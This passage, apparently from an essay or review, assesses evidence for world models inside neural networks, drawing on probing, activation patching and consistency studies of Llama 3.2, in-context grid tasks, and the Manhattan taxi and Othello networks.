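Tehenan and colleagues looked for a world model in a language model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. They wrote prompts using 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes could identify the relation almost perfectly from the model's activity at the last word of a prompt.

They also asked whether the relations were arranged like directions in space, with "above" opposite "below". At the deepest layer they tested, left and right missed being exact opposites by 15°, above and below by 63°, and in front and behind by 84°. After they projected the activity onto three dimensions, all three pairs were within about 12° of being opposites. The spatial arrangement therefore appears mainly after the projection, and directions line up by chance more easily in three dimensions than in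 the network's original thousands of dimensions.

Tehenan and colleagues tested whether the direction for a spatial relation plays a causal role by adding it to the network's activity and then asking the network where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 trials. It matched in all 100 trials for each of above, below and left, but in 79 for right, 62 for in front and 5 for behind. Guessing among the six relations would give about 17 matches per 100. The researchers suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several tokens. That doesn't explain the result for "behind", and if the number of tokens matters, the edits may be changing how the network represents words more than how it represents places.

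The prompts strengthen this worry. The relation is explicit in a prompt such as "The cup is above the table", so a program that searched for the word "above" would do as well as the probe. By Li and colleagues' standard, it is doubtful that this representation counts as learned.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to measure the problem. The floor is the score one could get from simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the whole input. What matters is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

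(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0.6 is three-quarters of the way from a floor of 0 to a ceiling of 0.8, but only a quarter of the way from 0.5 to 0.9. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies on geography, Othello boards, truth and the demographics of users. Some of their claims held up, but the input text largely explained others. With Tehenan and colleagues' simplest prompts, the floor would be almost as high as the ceiling, so we could learn very little from a probe's score.

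### Relations that the text leaves out

A better test is to ask a model about something the prompt implies but doesn't state. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) did this in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* with 11 open-weight models, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. They told each model that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol, then asked how Alice and Carol were related. They ran similar tests with ages, biological interactions and other relations. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't just recalling facts about familiar people.

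The researchers next used two prompts, one about Alice, Beth and Carol, and the other about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. They replaced the network's internal activity at the first "Beth" with its activity at "Eve". The network then answered that Eve's mother was Alice and that her daughter was Carol, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the first family. If the network had attached "has mother Daisy" to Eve's name, it should have answered that her mother was Daisy. The result suggests that the network represents the structure of a family separately from the names in it.

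Another experiment tested whether the network works out Carol's place in the whole family as it reads, or stores two separate links and joins them when asked a question. Qin and colleagues replaced the network's activity for the second link with activity from a prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother, which would make Carol Alice's sister. The network generally still answered that Carol was Alice's granddaughter, so it was mostly storing separate links. There were exceptions, especially in family trees, and the researchers don't know why.

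These links need not be consistent with each other. After Qin and colleagues edited a small part of the network's stored information, the network gave the contradictory answers that Alice's daughter was Beth and that Beth's mother was Daisy.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe that finds a stated relation, because the network draws a new conclusion and the edits change its conclusions predictably. It reveals something more like a set of notes that the network can combine than a single map. That still fits Li and colleagues' idea of a local world model, which operates only for some inputs. They think this is probably the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

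### Representations that go unused

A network can also represent a structure without using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave language models a long list of the words from a random walk across it. As the list grew, the models' internal activity came to reflect the grid, with neighbouring words represented similarly. They then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and asked them to apply it to another word.

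Four open-weight models reached only about 40% accuracy on a grid of 16 words. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading models in 2025, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues couldn't examine the internal representations of those two models.

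Better prompts can reduce this failure. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) adopted Li and colleagues' definition and tested nine models from seven families. They added complete worked examples before the question, each with the words arranged differently on a grid. The examples raised accuracy, although probes could read the grid about equally well without them. Erasing the grid information hurt performance more when the examples were present, which suggests that the models used it more. Matsutani and colleagues caution that this greater use explains only part of the improvement, since examples also allow shortcuts such as eliminating unlikely answers.

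A language model can therefore meet the "causal" condition on one prompt and fail it on another. Most of these experiments also concern static structure and don't show that a language model predicts how the world will change.

### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) judged networks by whether their outputs were consistent with one another. Their main example was the Manhattan taxi networks, which were small, specialised models that had to learn a map of 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from the shortest routes and another from random walks.

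Both chose a legal next turn almost every time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested what they call compression, which means that a network accepts the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. In a separate test, they forced the networks to take detours. Beckmann and colleagues later looked for the map inside the same networks. The last two rows of the table give the results from Beckmann and colleagues, and the other rows give those from Vafa and colleagues.

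| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Compression score (true map = 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes with a random detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with a random detour at 50% of turns | 0% | 97% |
| Intersections that can be read reliably from internal activity | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection read correctly, given a move | 23.5% | 89.2% |

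Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the tangled street map from the random-walk network. Both the map and that network's low compression score were misleading. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct intersection from the network's activity in all of them, including 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The failures came later, on long or unusual continuations. When the researchers moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, but they could still read the starting position in nearly every case.

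This network even has something like a predictor. When the researchers inserted the representation of an intersection and then supplied a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of the streets tested.

Changes in training can make the outputs more coherent. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network on the random walks to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The network's compression score was 0.71, and the map reconstructed from its outputs looked more like Manhattan.

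### A test of the popular reading

The network trained on shortest routes is a better counterexample to the popular reading than the one behind the tangled map. It is very good at the task it was trained for: given a start and destination that it hadn't seen paired in training, it found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Yet Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only about one intersection in eight from inside it, whereas we should find a good map there if success guaranteed an accurate model.

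The network does contain some information about the city. Beckmann and colleagues found that it represents the direction of the destination and uses this to steer. The popular reading could be weakened to the claim that a successful system must contain some information about its world, but people usually mean far more than that by a world model. The network may store a better map in a form these probes miss, though its failures on detours make this less likely.

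A defender of the popular reading can reply that this network was not really capable. It was trained on one narrow task, and it completed only 8% of its routes when detours replaced one turn in ten. Someone who knew the city would find another way. The network trained on random walks, which covered far more varied routes, handled most detours and had an accurate map. This pattern fits the newer theorems, which apply only to agents that succeed at many goals or in many altered environments.

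Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. A network trained on championship games and another trained on synthetic games looked about equally good on the usual tests. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the first failed immediately, while the second still played legal games almost every time. Strong players avoid most of the positions that a network would need to see to learn the rules fully.

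The reply is persuasive, but it changes the claim. Success alone is no longer enough to show a world model. We also have to show that the success extends to altered tasks, and decide how many alterations are enough. Better performance also doesn't always mean a better map. Beckmann and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger network, both trained on random walks, whose internal maps were about equally accurate. The smaller one lost its place less often and completed 78% of their detour tests, compared with 63% for the larger one.

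Language models are much broader than a taxi network, so the revised argument has more force for them, but their breadth is uneven. In Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle in which the clues fully determined where three people sat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set, so its compression score was only 0.21. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested 13 newer models on spatial descriptions in several languages and found that identifying the objects in a scene and identifying which objects contained which were quite separate abilities.

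More recent models can write out a world model as a computer program, which makes its mistakes easier to see. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, write such programs for a set of games. Of the 134 programs that ran properly, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference, and the main error was adding structure that the reference didn't have. These programs show what a language model can construct when asked, which may differ from anything it represents internally while answering an ordinary question.
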